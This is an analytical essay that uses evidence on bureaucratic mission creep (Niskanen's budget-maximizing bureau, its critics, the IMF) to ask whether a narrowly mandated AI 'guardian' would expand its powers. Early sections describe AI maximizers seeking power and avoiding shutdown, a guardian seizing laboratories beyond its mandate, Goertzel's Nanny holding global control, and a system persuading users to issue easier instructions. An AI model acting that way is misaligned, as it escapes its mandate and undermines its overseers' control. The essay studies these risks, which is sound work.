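# Bureaucratic mission creep as evidence about AI guardians that follow norms

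## What the comparison between agencies and AI guardians is meant to test

Mission creep is growth in the tasks or powers an organization exercises, beyond what people first understood its mandate to cover. The mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a legislature, a group of member states or another authorized body formally gives the organization. Mission creep has occurred in government departments, peacekeeping missions, intelligence services and central banks. These cases bear on whether a powerful AI system with a narrow job would keep to it.

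A guardian is a powerful AI with the limited job of preventing catastrophes while people go on deciding everything else. Those who expect a guardian to spread beyond its job usually reason from how maximizers behave. A system built to minimize the chance of catastrophe can nearly always lower it a little further by watching more people, holding more resources and making itself harder to switch off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites formal results showing that, for a wide range of goals without a time limit, maximizers seek power over their environment, and that they avoid shutdown if they know that a shutdown button exists.

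The reply is that nobody has to build a maximizer. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that even a very intelligent system can work on tasks of bounded scope and duration, and that such tasks need not give it any reason to gather power. If the guardian also chooses actions by what the rules and its role require, and never by which action yields the best outcome, it seems to have no motive to expand.

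Public agencies are the proposed counterexample to this reply. An agency has a limited mandate, its staff work from statutes, manuals and professional standards, and it is hard to name a single quantity that it maximizes. Agencies have still often expanded. It is much harder to establish whether they did so for reasons that an AI system would share, and most of the disagreement is about that question.

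### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) described a guardian in unusual detail. He reasoned that nobody can halt technological progress, that small groups can do more and more damage with it, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable. He therefore proposed a temporary protector, somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would maintain stability while humanity worked out how to build far more powerful AI safely.

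Goertzel wrote the Nanny's limits into its goals. It would have strong inhibitions against changing those goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would also have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and stop people from developing any technology that could keep it from meeting its other goals. Finally, it would have to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misread its instructions.

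This mandate is broad for a limited job. Ending scarcity goes well beyond preventing catastrophes, and the Nanny itself judges which technologies threaten its work. The time limit can also be extended. If the hard problems are still unsolved after 200 years, Goertzel suggests, people might launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more, so it could hold power for four centuries without breaking a rule.

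Goertzel answers the objection that power corrupts by saying that it describes human psychology and is no "general law of intelligent systems". He argues that evolution did not build people to pursue fixed goals, and that an AI built to pursue them has no reason to turn selfish or greedy. Critics had also cited Steve Omohundro's paper on "basic AI drives" to him as proof that any AI would seek resources and power. Goertzel replies that Omohundro's arguments are mainly evolutionary and apply to systems that compete with rough equals, which the Nanny would not have. But he adds that the Nanny's goals would include keeping this superiority for 200 years, so in his design the builders ask the AI to hold power. He also concedes that the risk of misread goals has no perfect solution, since the Nanny could also misread the instruction to be open-minded.

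Goertzel specifies that the Nanny is goal-directed, picking the actions it calculates will best achieve its goals, and this is why he is confident that it would not be corrupted. He did not extend his proposal to a guardian that follows norms. Such a guardian would look more like a government agency than the Nanny does, so his answer about human psychology does not automatically apply to it.

### Choosing by expected utility

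An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that always chooses the option whose outcomes have the highest probability-weighted value on one fixed scale. Suppose a guardian's only job is to prevent an engineered pandemic this year, and it assigns a utility of 100 to a year without a pandemic and 0 to a year with one. It can either inspect the laboratories its mandate covers, which leaves a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, or take control of every laboratory in the world, which leaves a 1 percent chance.

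- Inspect within the mandate: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98
- Take control of every laboratory: 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99

The maximizer takes control, even though the margin is only one point, because nothing else counts in the calculation. A designer who dislikes this result can add a penalty, for instance by making every outcome worth 5 points less if the guardian has seized laboratories to reach it. Taking control then scores 94, and the guardian stays within its mandate, but only while the danger is small. If inspection alone left a 10 percent chance of a pandemic, it would score 90 against 94 for taking control, and the guardian would again take over. Even with a penalty of this kind, a maximizer exceeds its mandate whenever the stakes are high enough.

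A norm-following agent instead asks whether a guardian in its position may enter laboratories outside its mandate. If the answer is no, it stays out, regardless of the difference between 98 and 99.

### Acting on consequences and acting on appropriateness

Social scientists drew this contrast for people well before anyone applied it to machines. March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, distinguish two logics of action. Under a logic of consequences, people choose among alternatives by estimating how well each would serve their objectives. Under a logic of appropriateness, they call up an identity or role and match its obligations to the situation. Olsen and March write in *The logic of appropriateness* that people follow the rules of a role because they see them as natural, rightful, expected and legitimate. A 2007 post on the blog Organizations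 and Markets, *The Logic of Appropriateness*, lists the questions such a person asks: what kind of situation is this, who am I, and what is the appropriate thing for someone like me to do? An inspector who notices a suspicious laboratory outside her district may pass the file to a colleague because that is what inspectors do, without estimating what harm the delay might cause.

March and Olsen think that any particular action probably involves both logics, and they list several accounts of how the two combine. On one account, people follow whichever logic is clearer, so they calculate when their preferences are precise and the rules vague, and follow the rules when the rules are clear and the consequences murky. On another, one logic sets the broad constraints and the other fills in the details. On a third, people enter a new activity for instrumental reasons, gain experience, and develop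 rules and identities that they pass on to their successors. Some scholars on each side also regard the rival logic as a special case of their own. Calling an agency a pure norm-follower would therefore be too simple. At most its staff lean that way, and if its mandate is vague they may lean less than its manuals suggest.

The same paper gives a reason to expect organizations that mostly follow rules to expand. An organization that has become good at something starts to notice problems its skills could solve, and then comes to see solving them as desirable. March and Olsen's example is the European state. Its builders wanted to win a war or collect taxes, and found over time that they had laid the foundations of strong permanent institutions. None of them needed to be trying to maximize the size of the state. However, March and Olsen offer this as an illustration, and they also hold that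 competence is mainly a stabilizing force. People who have mastered one set of rules have less and less reason to try another, which they call a competency trap. Both tendencies are plausible, and only the history of particular organizations can show which one prevailed and when.

### Proposals for norm-following AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should be trained to meet the normative standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, rather than to satisfy human preferences, as is usual. They think the people a system affects should negotiate those standards. In their view, existing methods already do something like this under another name, because paid annotators who compare two chatbot answers mostly judge which is more helpful or less harmful by a given standard, rather than which they personally want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving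 Social Norms* (2026) takes up this argument and also objects that the training signal is fixed when the data are collected, while people and the world keep changing. In *Alignment is social* (2025), Gillian Hadfield similarly considers static written constitutions for AI insufficient and wants AI systems that can adapt as a society's norms shift.

Following norms is an attractive approach for an AI guardian because avoiding catastrophe is largely a matter of knowing what not to do, and most norms are prohibitions that leave a wide range of conduct permitted. Within that range, the system has no best policy to pursue, so it has no goal that more control would help it reach. People also learn their society's norms fairly well, whereas attempts to write down human values in full have been less successful.

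The approach has known weak points. A system that is still pursuing a goal tends to find the nearest plan that its prohibitions don't cover, so adding prohibitions to a maximizer is not enough to make it a norm-following agent. Norms also developed among beings with human abilities. A rule that lets anyone argue for a policy is harmless among ordinary speakers, but might not be if one party could persuade nearly everybody.

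Zhi-Xuan and colleagues work through a subtler difficulty that bears directly on mandates. Imagine a system whose task depends on its current instructions. Write *s* for the state of the world at a given moment, *c* for the instructions then in force, and *R(s, c)* for the reward that the system earns. Within any one set of instructions it does as its users ask. But if it adds up its rewards over time, its overall utility is

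U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

and this sum runs across all the instructions it ever receives. The system therefore gains by bringing about instructions that are easy to satisfy, perhaps by persuading its users to issue them. A guardian designed like this would have a stake in what its own mandate contained.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest fixing this by leaving a gap in the system's preferences. The system would rank one outcome against another only if both came about under the same sequence of instructions. It would try to do well at whatever job it had, with no reliable tendency to steer towards a different one. They admit that it remains unclear how to engineer this at scale. The people who run public agencies have no such gap in their preferences. They testify about their own statutes, ask for amendments and help to draft them. An AI guardian could therefore, in principle,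 behave better than any agency in this respect.

Adaptable norms can have the opposite effect. A guardian with a fixed list of rules will eventually face dangers the list does not cover. A guardian that follows norms as they develop has to judge what its role now requires, and a body that interprets its own role can widen it in good faith.

### Why "agencies are not maximizers" needs care

It is tempting to put the counterexample in one line: agencies do not maximize expected utility, and they expand anyway. Taken literally, the first half is close to meaningless, because of a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement. Consider an agent that chooses between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and suppose that its preferences satisfy four conditions:

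- completeness: it can compare any two lotteries;
- transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle;
- continuity: small changes in probability do not produce abrupt reversals;
- independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

Then there is a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

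Σ L(ω) u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω) u(ω)

where the sums run over every outcome ω. The function is unique except that one may multiply it by a positive number and add a constant. Such an agent behaves *as if* it were maximizing expected utility. The theorem does not imply that the agent carries out any such calculation, or that *u* describes anything it cares about.

The conditions are very easy to meet. Drexler points out that an agent satisfies them if it takes no actions, values all outcomes equally, or acts only once. A central bank also counts as a perfect maximizer if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact history it produced and 0 to every other history. This function fits everything the bank has done but doesn't help predict what it will do next year. Inferring goals from behaviour is also hard because, as Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs.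 A health agency that raises an alarm may care about the public and think an outbreak is likely. It may just as well think an outbreak is unlikely but worry about its reputation if it fails to warn of one.

The narrower claim worth testing is that no stable objective about outcomes, which an observer could write down in advance, predicts what agencies do from case to case, and that rules, routines and professional standards predict it better. Researchers who favour this view speak of organizational culture, the shared beliefs and habits that staff use to decide what counts as their job. The main rival is budget maximization, the hypothesis that agency heads seek the largest budget their funders will accept. If the evidence supported this hypothesis, agencies would be maximizers of a sort, and the counterexample would fail.

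Drexler observes that a system composed of rational agents need not maximize any utility function, because there is no canonical way to add up the members' utilities. So an agency may have no overall objective even if many of its staff are pursuing promotion. If their careers drive its growth, the agency's mission creeps without the agency being a maximizer, but the agency is then a poor model for an AI guardian, which has no career to advance.

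None of this shows that a capable AI must end up as a maximizer whatever its designers intend, and a norm-following guardian is at least a coherent goal. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. The standard argument for the completeness condition is that others could exploit an agent with gaps in its preferences through a series of bad trades. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the condition, replying that the agent can protect itself by never accepting an offer it likes less than something it has already turned down.

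### The argument in steps

With those cautions in place, the argument from agencies to guardians runs as follows.

1. Many agencies with limited mandates have come to exercise tasks or powers that those mandates did not originally cover.
2. No stable objective about outcomes predicts what these agencies do. Their staff act largely on rules, roles and professional standards.
3. Therefore mission creep does not require a maximizer.
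4. The causes of creep in agencies do not depend on peculiarly human traits such as ambition or fear of blame, and they would also act on an AI guardian that follows norms.
5. Those causes usually prevail over whatever holds an organization back.
6. Therefore a norm-following guardian would probably creep.

Line 3 is the weak conclusion, and a single well-documented agency that expanded beyond its mission without maximizing anything would be enough to establish it. It blocks the inference from "this guardian does not maximize" to "this guardian will keep to its job". Someone who accepts it may still believe, on other grounds, that a particular guardian would behave perfectly.

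Line 6 is the strong conclusion, and it needs much more support. Goertzel's remark about human psychology is in effect a denial of line 4, since it implies that agencies creep because people staff them. March and Olsen's point about competence suggests a cause that might also apply to machines, because it depends more on having abilities than on wanting status. Even there, though, people notice the new problems and decide to take them on. Line 5 is a claim about frequency, and famous cases of creep cannot support it, because agencies seldom become famous for declining new work or losing their powers.

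A principal is the person or body on whose behalf an agency or AI system acts, such as a legislature, a group of member states or a developer. An agency's new tasks often come from its principal, and an agency that accepts them is doing what its rules require. An AI guardian might accumulate power in the same way, without seeking it. The people who write the mandates would then have to fix the problem, and improving the guardian's motives would do little.

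### Five questions for each case

The same five questions apply to every agency, and the answers bear on different steps of the argument.

1. What did the mandate contain? Some apparent creep vanishes on a reading of the founding text, because the drafters granted a power that nobody used for years.
2. What grew? Scope is what an organization does in practice, as distinct from how much money or staff it has. An agency that doubles its staff to do the same job has not crept, and one that takes on a new power with a shrinking budget has.
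3. Who moved first? The agency may have reached for the task, its principal may have assigned it, or outsiders may have asked for help that no other body offered.
4. What drove the growth? Ambition and fear of blame would count against carrying the case over to AI. Vague instructions, spare capability or a gap that other bodies left open would count for it.
5. Did anyone reverse it? Retrenchment is the loss or surrender of tasks or powers that an organization had taken on. Legislatures can rewrite a statute, cut off funds or close an agency. Goertzel raised the corresponding question about his Nanny himself: what if, shortly after its launch, somebody spotted a fatal flaw and nobody could undo the mistake? His whole answer was "Oops."

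## The budget-maximizing bureaucrat and how the model fared in tests

The economist William Niskanen gave the budget-maximization hypothesis its standard form in a 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, after working as an analyst at the RAND Corporation and the US Department of Defense. He assumed that officials act from self-interest, as people in business do. According to David Weimer, a political scientist who studied under him, economists at the time usually assumed that officials selflessly corrected market failures.

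### The 1971 model

Niskanen defines a bureau as a non-profit organization that is funded mainly by a grant or appropriation and whose staff may not keep any money left over. Its sponsor, usually a legislature, knows how much it values each level of output but not what that output costs. The bureau knows both. It offers a total output in exchange for a total budget, and the sponsor accepts or rejects the offer without haggling. Since a refusal leaves the sponsor with nothing, it accepts any offer worth at least the budget requested.

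Niskanen (1968) introduced the budget-maximizing model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget. He listed what such a person might care about: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and the ease of managing the bureau and of making changes. He argued that all of these rise with the total budget. He thought the assumption would also hold for officials who cared little about money and wanted to serve the public, since they need funds too.

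Let Q be the bureau's output, and suppose that

Benefit to the sponsor = 100Q − Q²

Minimum cost = 20Q + Q²

Output is efficient when one more unit adds as much to cost as to benefit. Here, 100 − 2Q = 20 + 2Q, so Q is 20. The benefit is then 1,600 and the cost 800, which leaves a surplus of 800.

The bureau goes further. It can ask for a budget equal to the whole benefit, which keeps rising until output reaches 50. But the budget must also cover the cost, and the two curves meet earlier, where 100Q − Q² = 20Q + Q². The bureau therefore chooses an output of 40, where benefit and cost are both 2,400 and no surplus remains. The last unit costs about 100 to produce and is worth about 20, but the sponsor's gains on earlier units pay for the loss. An auditor would find no waste in the ordinary sense, because the bureau makes every unit as cheaply as possible, even though it makes twice as many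 units as it should.

If production is cheap enough, the bureau has money to spare. With a cost of 20Q + 0.2Q², it can expand to 50 units, where the benefit peaks at 2,500. Those units cost only 1,500, so the bureau has 1,000 left to spend as it likes. Niskanen called this "fat", and he expected the bureau not to help anyone measure it.

### More output is not a new task

The bureau in Niskanen's model makes a single product, and he left agencies with several products to later work. The model predicts that the bureau will make too much of that product and spend too much money on it. A highway agency that builds twice as many roads as it should fits this prediction while staying within its mandate, so evidence of budget maximization is not by itself evidence of mission creep.

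Extending the model to cover new tasks requires an extra assumption about how much money comes with each task. New tasks often bring new money, so a head who wants money will look for them, but might turn down a task expected to bring in little. Niskanen came close to this extension when he predicted that bureaus would spend much of their time promoting demand for their output, for example by citing a public "need" or a military "requirement" to be met whatever it cost.

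Niskanen's own remedy for oversized budgets also complicates the extension, because it involved a good deal of movement across the boundaries between mandates. He complained that governments severely limited new outputs by existing bureaus and liked to merge bureaus that did similar work. He wanted bureaus to be free to take up products that other bureaus provided, so that competition would hold costs down.

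### Officials who want something other than a large budget

Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger made the first major revision to the model in 1974. They proposed that officials maximize the discretionary budget, which is the difference between the total budget and the lowest cost of producing the output the sponsor expects. Officials can spend this money on extra staff, equipment or comfortable offices. The economist David Friedman illustrates the point in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* with two imaginary officials. Abe has ten million dollars and must spend 9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms. Bernie has one million dollars and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie, even though Abe's budget is ten times as large.

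In the worked example, the gap between benefit and cost is 80Q − 2Q², which is largest when Q is 20. A bureau that wants slack, and can still make an all-or-nothing offer, produces this efficient quantity and charges 1,600 for work that costs 800. The sponsor again gets no net benefit, but now because of padding rather than overproduction. Such a bureau has much less reason to expand what it does, since it gains no slack from a new task that uses up all the money attached to it.

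Niskanen came to this view in stages. In 1975 he assumed that officials value both output and the discretionary budget. In *A Reassessment* (Niskanen 1996), he called his original theory incomplete and in important respects wrong, and dropped budget maximization altogether in favour of maximizing the discretionary budget. The old model had implied that bureaus usually produce efficiently, which did not match what he had seen in government. He also suspected that his years in defence had misled him. Military officers can win promotion only within their own service, so they have an unusually strong interest in its size, while officials who can move to another agency have less reason to care about the size of their own.

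He kept one exception, for officials devoted to their bureau's output, whom the economist Anthony Downs had called zealots. A zealot cuts waste in order to produce more. In the example, a zealot facing a passive sponsor would choose 40 units, exactly as the budget maximizer does, so overproduction alone does not prove self-interest. Niskanen, who considered himself a zealot for efficiency, believed, though, that zealots usually lose to colleagues and politicians who would rather spend the slack in other ways.

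The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy (1985), in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, objected that the whole literature was vague about what officials want. He pointed out that Niskanen used "budget" in two senses without noticing. An agency's running costs cover its staff and offices, but its programme budget also includes money that it passes on. The senior staff of a grants office that hands out billions may be no better off if it receives another billion. Pressing for a larger budget also takes effort, and any one official has only a limited chance of affecting the result, so rational officials will press for one only if their personal gain, multiplied by that chance, outweighs the effort.

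In Dunleavy's alternative, known as bureau-shaping, senior officials care more about the kind of work they do than about the size of the budget. They prefer interesting policy work in small units close to political leaders, and are often happy to let other bodies have the routine jobs and the large budgets that go with them.

His work on British public housing contains a good example. In 1966–67, at the height of the building boom, local authorities' own architects designed half of the new dwellings, and private architects and contractors designed the rest. By 1973 the programme was half the size, but the authorities' architects designed 75 percent of it. Birmingham's architects had spent the late 1960s drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they were again designing most of their department's housing, which was more interesting work. This shows that a smaller budget can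 leave professional staff with better jobs, though not that the architects wanted the cuts.

### A sponsor that bargains back

Other critics questioned the sponsor's passivity rather than the official's motives. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argued that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can practise perfect price discrimination, that is, charge the sponsor the full value of every unit. Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, kept Niskanen's curves and his budget-maximizing official but modelled a legislative committee that tries to get a good deal. Their committee pays a flat price per unit, which they considered a realistic rule of thumb for legislators who cannot see true costs.

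The outcome then depends on whether the committee reveals what the service is worth to it. If the committee hides this and makes the bureau state how much it would supply at each price, the bureau cannot tell whether exaggerating its costs would raise or lower its budget, and its best reply is to report its true average cost. The committee then picks the efficient output. If the committee reveals its demand, the bureau can work out which price will bring in the most money and report its costs accordingly.

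With the curves from the worked example, the results are as follows. The slack-seeking bureau is included for comparison.

| Arrangement | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Sponsor's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget maximizer, passive sponsor | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Slack seeker, passive sponsor | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 0 |
| Budget maximizer, committee reveals its demand | 25 | 1,250 | 1,125 | 625 |
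| Budget maximizer, committee hides its demand | 20 | 800 | 800 | 800 |

So even a committee that loses the bargaining game completely gets 25 units instead of 40, if it represents the whole legislature and sticks to a flat price per unit. If it drops the flat price and also reveals its demand, the bureau can tailor its claimed costs to the committee's valuation, and output returns to 40.

Niskanen had defended his assumption of a passive sponsor by arguing that committees attract legislators who want more of the service than their colleagues do. Miller and Moe examined this by dividing the legislature into three equal groups, each paying a third of the cost. If the group with the highest demand controls the committee and accounts for two thirds of all demand, while the middle group accounts for the other third, output is again 40. Niskanen's result is therefore a special case of their model.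 But if demand is still more concentrated, output can instead fall below the efficient level, even though the bureau still wants the largest budget it can get. The committee needs the middle group's votes, and when that group accounts for only a tenth of total demand, it will not approve more than 5 units, a quarter of the efficient output.

Miller and Moe concluded that the legislature is mainly responsible for oversized government, because it chooses its own committees and methods of oversight. Niskanen later accepted much of this. He said that asking whether bureaus or legislatures cause excessive budgets is like asking which blade of a pair of scissors does the cutting.

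### Tests on spending

Niskanen's 1971 book set out a theory without testing it, as Sandler noted in a review of the later edition, *Bureaucracy and Public Economics*. The economist Thomas McGuire made the first direct attempt to test it in 1981. He saw that the model has the surprising implication that demand for public services should look elastic, meaning that a 1 percent rise in unit cost reduces the quantity by more than 1 percent. This is because a bureau that spends its whole budget on output must cut back sharply when its unit costs rise, and because its budget equals the benefit of what it produces, the budget falls too.

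The worked example shows why this is a real test, because spending moves in opposite directions in the two cases even though the public values the service the same in both. When the cost rises from 20Q + Q² to 30Q + Q², Niskanen's bureau reduces its output from 40 to 35, and its budget falls from 2,400 to 2,275. If the sponsor were buying the efficient amount at cost, output would fall only from 20 to 17.5, and spending would rise from 800 to about 831.

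McGuire compared this prediction, and a related one about the demand for public employees, with existing estimates of government spending and concluded that the estimates supported neither. Niskanen thought the evidence was mixed but broadly favourable, and cited estimates by Thomas Borcherding and Robert Deacon for state and local services. He also conceded that even a favourable result would not be conclusive, since nobody knows how elastic the public's underlying demand is. If that demand is itself elastic, elastic spending is not evidence of a budget-maximizing bureau.

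*The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat* (Blais and Dion, 1991) collected appraisals of the model and evidence from its first two decades. Weimer describes the overall record as mixed. One chapter, *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes* (Kiewiet, 1991), reports a study in which Borcherding related the growth of government to income, wealth and population. Rising public demand accounted for only about half of the growth. Budget-maximizing officials might explain some of the rest, but so might organized interests, legislators who trade favours, or anything else Borcherding's variables left out. Niskanen acknowledged that none of the tests of overspending clearly separates political explanations from bureaucratic ones.

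He relied most on work by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal on school districts in Oregon and New York. In these districts, a fallback budget takes effect if voters reject the proposed one. Where the fallback was too small to keep the schools running, spending per pupil was about 15 percent higher than where it was large enough. One would expect this if the threat of closed schools makes voters accept a larger budget than they want.

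The finding is good evidence for one half of Niskanen's model, the all-or-nothing offer, but weaker evidence for the other half, the official whose career depends on the size of the budget. Miller and Moe consider school budgets the most realistic application of his theory, but they point out that the school board makes the offer, in the role of a legislature, to a large and fairly passive electorate. The result requires someone who controls the agenda and wants to spend more than the typical voter does, but that person need not be an official of the kind Niskanen describes.

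### Tests on pay and preferences

A more direct test is whether officials gain from growth. In *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, Johnson and Libecap (1989) estimated how agency growth affected salaries in a random sample of white-collar US federal employees. They found no significant positive relationship, and noted that civil service rules shield most federal employees from swings in their agency's staffing or appropriations. The finding undercuts the simplest version of the theory, in which staff push for growth to raise their own pay. It is weaker evidence against a version about agency heads, who are few in any such sample and may value power or reputation more than salary. Niskanen cited the study as a reason for dropping the assumption that bureaucrats maximize their budgets.

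*The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), by the political scientist Julie Dolan, uses surveys and interviews from 1996 and 1997 to compare the spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the top career officials in the US government, with those of the general public. According to Government Executive (2002), a magazine for federal managers, the executives favoured more spending than the public did on only two of 15 programmes, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives.

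Dolan also found that executives generally did not make an exception for their own agencies. Career officials at the Department of Health and Human Services wanted less spending than the public did on health care, child care and AIDS research, all of which fell under their department. They thought public schools were more deserving of an increase.

Dolan acknowledged that the public is an imperfect comparison group. People tell pollsters that government is wasteful and then ask for more of nearly every programme, and executives know much better than they do how much government already spends. A survey also records opinions rather than conduct. An executive may favour restraint and still defend her own division's budget request because that is part of her job. Even so, the executives surveyed are the people the theory describes, and they did not show the bias towards their own budgets that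 it implies.

Recent experiments have examined officials' priorities more closely, but have not tested whether they want larger budgets. *What Are the Priorities of Bureaucrats*, a 2023 working paper, studied more than 900 public procurement officials in Finland and Germany, who reported having considerable discretion and very few outside incentives. It used conjoint experiments, in which people choose between hypothetical outcomes that differ in several features at once. The officials cared most about avoiding suppliers with a record of bad performance. They also tried to avoid unexpectedly high prices but did not seek out low ones, which suggests they were more concerned with avoiding a bad purchase than with getting the best bargain.

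Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025), in *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, studied nearly 1,000 high-level officials in Pakistan. Each official chose two top priorities from a list of nine and then divided resources between them several times, while the researchers varied how much of one the official had to give up to get more of the other. The choices were generally consistent with maximizing a policy objective, though the objectives differed widely. Some officials insisted on having their two priorities together, while others were willing to trade one for the other. Individual officials can therefore behave very much like maximizers, but here they appeared to maximize a mix of policy goals, and the experiment gave them no chance to enlarge their own agencies.

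### Maximizing people in an agency that may maximize nothing

In Niskanen's simplest model, the head of the bureau makes every decision, so the bureau acts as though it were maximizing its budget. This stops being true once several people share control. A zealot wants more output, a deputy wants slack, an architect wants design work, and the committee that funds them wants contracts for its members' districts. The budget they bargain over may end up serving no single aim, as Drexler's point about groups of rational agents implies.

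If the career version of the theory is right, growth depends on how an organization rewards its staff. Agencies should grow fastest where promotion comes only from within and more money creates more senior posts. Changing the rewards should slow that growth, and Niskanen suggested in 1968 paying a bureau's top 5 percent less as its budget for a given output rose. Staff who gained nothing from their organization's size would have no career motive to expand it, but the organization could still overproduce if zealots ran it, since they want the output for its own sake.

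The evidence on pay and on executives' preferences counts against the career version as a general explanation, though it may well hold in places such as the armed services. Where it fails, growth must have other causes, and pay reform would do little to stop it. Legislatures may want more from agencies than the public does. Agency heads may care most about autonomy, as the political scientist James Q. Wilson argued, or staff may share a professional culture that gradually changes what they see as their job. None of these causes requires anyone to profit from a larger budget, and each could change an agency's tasks as well as its size.

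## The International Monetary Fund and growth through expert culture

Governments founded the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in 1944 to oversee a system of fixed exchange rates and to lend to members temporarily short of foreign currency. Between 2018 and 2022 its Executive Board, which represents the member countries, approved strategies on governance and corruption, social spending, digital money, climate change and gender. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office reviewed this growth in *The Evolving Application of the IMF's Mandate* (2024) and noted that the Fund's inflation-adjusted budget was almost the same in 2023 as in 2003.

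Budget maximization does not explain well why the Fund kept taking on new subjects for twenty years on a nearly flat budget. Its officials did care about money, since management asked for an increase in 2021 and got less than it wanted. The main alternative explanation is that the Fund grew because of the way its economists think.

### How rules and expertise give an organization power

In *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, the political scientists Barnett and Finnemore (1999) try to explain why such organizations often act in ways that the states behind them neither intended nor expected. They start from the sociologist Max Weber's view that people in modern societies obey officials largely because officials apply impersonal rules. An official who says "those are the rules" does not seem to be exercising power, which makes the power harder to resist. Specialist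 knowledge adds to officials' power, because politicians who cannot check a bureau's calculations have to rely on its advice. The World Bank influenced development policy far more than its share of aid money would suggest, and Barnett and Finnemore attribute this to its experts and its reputation for neutrality.

Organizations use this authority to sort people into categories, define what counts as a problem, and spread models of good conduct. Any of these can enlarge an organization's job. Barnett and Finnemore cite Western-style police training, which the United Nations and the European Union sponsor in other countries because they think it helps democracy. A professional police force needs courts and prisons to deal with the people it arrests. Courts need lawyers, and lawyers need a code of law. The sponsors end up with a programme to remake a whole legal system, and each step looks reasonable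 to anyone who has accepted the one before.

The same habits can lead an organization to defeat its own purposes. Barnett and Finnemore call this behaviour pathological when it comes from bureaucratic culture, and they describe five sources of it:

- Irrationality of rationalization: procedures become ends in themselves. By one observer's account, World Bank staff set development goals to fit the data they already collected.
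- Bureaucratic universalism: officials apply general rules where local conditions differ. In the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, the IMF prescribed roughly the budget cuts and high interest rates it had used in Latin America, although the Asian governments had not been overspending.
- Normalization of deviance: exceptions turn into routine. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, lowered its barriers to sending refugees home little by little, and involuntary returns became more common.
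- Insulation: staff with similar training stop taking in outside information. A World Bank report on Lesotho described a country that geographers and historians would hardly have recognized, but one whose problems the Bank knew how to solve.
- Cultural contestation: departments hold conflicting ideas of the job. UNHCR's protection lawyers defended refugees' legal rights, while its regional bureaus were readier to risk an early return if it might help a peace agreement.

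These are only tendencies, and Barnett and Finnemore expect them to be worse where missions are vague, feedback is weak and professional training is strong. Most of them explain failure better than growth, and attachment to procedure can even keep an organization from taking on unfamiliar work. Insulation is most closely connected to mission creep, because it strengthens the tendency March and Olsen saw in competent organizations to find problems that suit their skills.

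### The trouble with assuming what officials want

Principal-agent theory treats an international organization as an agent that its member states, the principals, have hired to do a job. Scholars use it to study how the states can make sure the agent does that job. Barnett and Finnemore object that the theory yields predictions only if one knows in advance what the agent wants and that this differs from what the principals want. This is easy to know for a lawyer or a doctor, who already needed to earn a living before any particular client hired them. But states create an international organization and write its mission statement, so it is unclear where it would get separate goals.

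Barnett and Finnemore prefer to find out what an organization's staff want by studying their training, professional norms and arguments with one another. Niskanen assumes instead that the organization wants a bigger budget and more territory. Barnett and Finnemore call this hypothesis "rather battered" and point to officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe who opposed the expansion of their own organizations.

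This complaint about starting assumptions is fair but incomplete. In *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, Cortell and Peterson accept that culture explains what staff want, but argue that it cannot explain when they get it. They argue that this depends on whether the rules let staff act without members' prior approval, and on how members must vote to stop them. They also distinguish staff acting on their own authority from agenda-setting, in which staff persuade the members to agree. The Fund's recent growth looks like agenda-setting, since the Board approved each of the new strategies.

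### From payments deficits to structural conditions

In 1952 the Fund introduced the Stand-By Arrangement, a temporary loan that became the basis of its later lending. Fund economists then had to work out which policies would close a borrower's payments deficit, so that it could repay. Jacques Polak, one of their number, published a model in 1957 that became their standard tool. In simplified form it rests on an identity taken from the balance sheet of a country's banking system:

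ΔM = ΔR + ΔD

Here ΔM is the growth of the money supply, ΔR the change in foreign reserves, and ΔD the growth of credit to domestic borrowers, including the government. If economists can predict how much extra money people will want to hold, controlling credit is enough to control reserves. Suppose people want to hold another 100 million pesos, and the country needs to add 30 million to its reserves. Credit can then grow by 70 million. If it grows by 120 million, the 20 million that people don't want to hold goes abroad, mostly to pay for imports, and reserves fall by that amount.

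Under this model, the loan condition is a single number, a ceiling on credit, and the government can decide what to cut. Suppose the government exceeds the ceiling every year because it has to cover a state railway's losses. An economist might conclude that the model is wrong, or that it is incomplete because it leaves out the railway. In *Rules for the World* (2004), Barnett and Finnemore argue that Fund economists repeatedly drew the second conclusion. When programmes failed, the economists added more of the domestic economy to their analysis, and the next borrower might then have to reform whatever they had added.

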